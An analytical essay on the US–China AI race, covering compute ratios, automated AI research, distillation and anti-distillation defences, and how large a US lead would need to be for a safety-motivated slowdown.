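The formula is invented, but the advantage would grow under any similar rule in which chips can replace people. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) uses the same nine-to-one ratio for the two countries' actual compute and argues that the US lead in compute will increasingly become a lead in speed and manpower. He also considers the objection that China might pool its chips while US companies couldn't. If three US labs split the American total equally, each would have three times as much compute as a single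 Chinese project with all of China's chips.

The quality of the AI models doing the research matters too. A US lab can use its best model for research before releasing it, as Anthropic could during the six weeks when only its staff had Mythos Preview. A Chinese lab has to use its own weaker model or whatever US models it can access.

There is some evidence that this has begun, but it comes mainly from the labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mostly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. Outsiders can't check the internal work he is referring to. The ECI scores don't show an acceleration up to July. The best US score rose from 153.1 on 1 December 2025 to 162.5 on 16 July 2026, or about 15 points a year, close to the earlier trend. But the scores stop just as Amodei's acceleration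 begins, so they can't rule it out. The State of AI Report still lists an open forecast for 2027 that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research given equal time and compute.

Faster US progress could shorten China's lag in time even as it widens the gap in capability. In the learning model described earlier, this happens only if the follower can see and copy the leader's new advances. If US labs kept their best models and methods to themselves, both the lag and the capability gap would grow.

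### How much would leak out?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls the benefits of following "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind someone else. Chinese labs can benefit through distillation, by using methods that US labs have already proven, or by waiting until specialised training data gets cheaper. They can also learn from secrets stolen by spies and from what researchers say at parties.

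The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top US labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. It estimates that this alone should put China about 13 months behind, but that distillation reduces the lag by about six and a half months. Sixteen is four doublings, so the estimate implies that a leading lab's compute, adjusted for better methods, doubles about every three months. This is much faster than methods alone have improved, so it must include the labs' growing supply of chips. The distillation figure is less certain because it relies on a few pieces of evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1 into smaller models.

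US labs are trying to stop other labs from training on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But customers can still see the actions a model takes while coding, such as editing a file or running a test. A Chinese lab can collect those actions, test whether the code works and train on the successes. The defences are therefore weakest for coding, the skill that automated AI research needs most.

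Published or leaked methods would reduce the US advantage most if automated research produced a few simple ideas. A new training method may fit in a paragraph, but thousands of small improvements to one lab's software would be hard to copy. A Chinese lab that stole a model's weights would get all of these improvements at once, along with the AI researcher itself, but would still have fewer chips to run it on than the US labs.

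If automated research is pulling US labs ahead, the best US score should rise much faster than 14 points a year over several releases, and each new Chinese record should be further below the best US score than the last one was. If China's lag grows without faster US progress, that would suggest the cause is the chip shortage or better defences against distillation.

### How much lead does a slowdown need?

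Amodei wants US labs to improve their models more slowly, without stopping training, so that safety work can keep up. He would start with independent evaluators inside each company, then have companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

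In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Simple arithmetic supports him if Chinese labs keep up their pace. Suppose that the US is six months ahead:

- If US labs slow to half speed, China draws level after 12 months. The US has made six months of normal progress by then, so it has gained six months of extra time.
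- If they slow to three-quarters speed, China draws level after 24 months. The US has made 18 months of normal progress, so it has again gained six months.

However gradually the US slows down, the extra time it gains equals its lead. A lead of about six months is therefore too short for the year or two that Amodei wants. The lead of 12 to 24 months in his company's optimistic scenario for 2028 would be just enough. Without a lead that long, his argument requires China to slow down too.

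People in Washington told Qian that the US needed to get further ahead before it could feel comfortable slowing down, but no one she asked could say how large a lead would be enough. She thinks their policies imply that a larger lead is always better, and she thinks "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) also asks which capabilities the US should lead in and for how long.

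Her criticism is largely right. Amodei's figures imply a target lead of one to two years, but he also wants the lead to be "as large as possible", so a government would have no point at which to stop widening it and start slowing down. The measures he recommends, including tighter export controls and action against distillation, would also help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors, regardless of any effect on safety.

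ChinaTalk instead questions the assumption that China would keep its pace if US labs slowed down. If US labs held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might barely change. Limits on US compute would shrink the lead more. At the rate implied by the Institute for Progress estimate, US labs would lose about three months of their lead if they gave up half their compute. ChinaTalk concludes that the US could probably slow down somewhat without losing its lead.

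That conclusion is plausible for a modest slowdown, but it depends on how much Chinese progress comes from drafting. Holding models back also doesn't slow the labs' internal work, so it wouldn't give safety researchers the extra time Amodei wants before more capable models exist.

A binding US slowdown looked unlikely in late 2026. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposed calls to slow development because he feared losing the lead over China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in November that would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, while keeping export controls on China. The US is also limited in how far it can widen its lead before slowing down. Chan points out in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that Beijing can retaliate by restricting rare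 earths and American data centres rely on many Chinese components.

If the US slowed down, the speed of Chinese progress would show who was right. The best Chinese ECI score rose at about 17 points a year from December 2025 to July 2026. If it kept rising that fast after US scores had slowed, the gap would close as Amodei fears. If it also slowed within a few months, that would mean Chinese labs had been depending heavily on US advances.

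### A method that needs less compute or different chips

US labs can adopt efficient methods too, so China would need a bigger change to narrow the gap permanently. Extra compute might stop making much difference, so that a lab with a tenth of the chips could train a model nearly as good. Or a new method might work well on chips that China can make in large numbers.

A method that needed fast memory more than fast arithmetic would suit Huawei's chips better than today's methods, but it would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China is short of. China would gain much more from a method that could train models well on many weakly linked chips with ordinary memory, because its factories could probably make a lot of those chips.

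US labs are more likely to find a new method first. Anson Ho, an Epoch AI researcher cited by ChinaTalk, sees little reason to expect labs with less compute to make software discoveries faster, since labs with more can run more experiments. Yao, despite his optimism, said in January that Chinese researchers were expert at getting the most out of few chips but not yet willing enough to take risks on the next paradigm. However, Chinese labs have a stronger reason to look for methods that avoid their shortages, which a US lab with plenty of Nvidia chips might not bother to do.

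Forecasters were unsure in 2024 how soon Chinese chips would be ready to train frontier models. Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether, if a Chinese company trained a frontier model before 2027, one would be trained mainly on Chinese chips by then. The forecast was 71% in October 2024 and 54% in November, with fewer than 30 people taking part. Meituan has since trained a model entirely on Chinese chips, but the model isn't among China's best.

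A Chinese flagship model trained on domestic chips would show that those chips had become good enough. It would also show that a new method had reduced the value of the US lead in compute, but only if the model still kept up with US models after US labs had spent several months using the same method on their much larger supply of chips.
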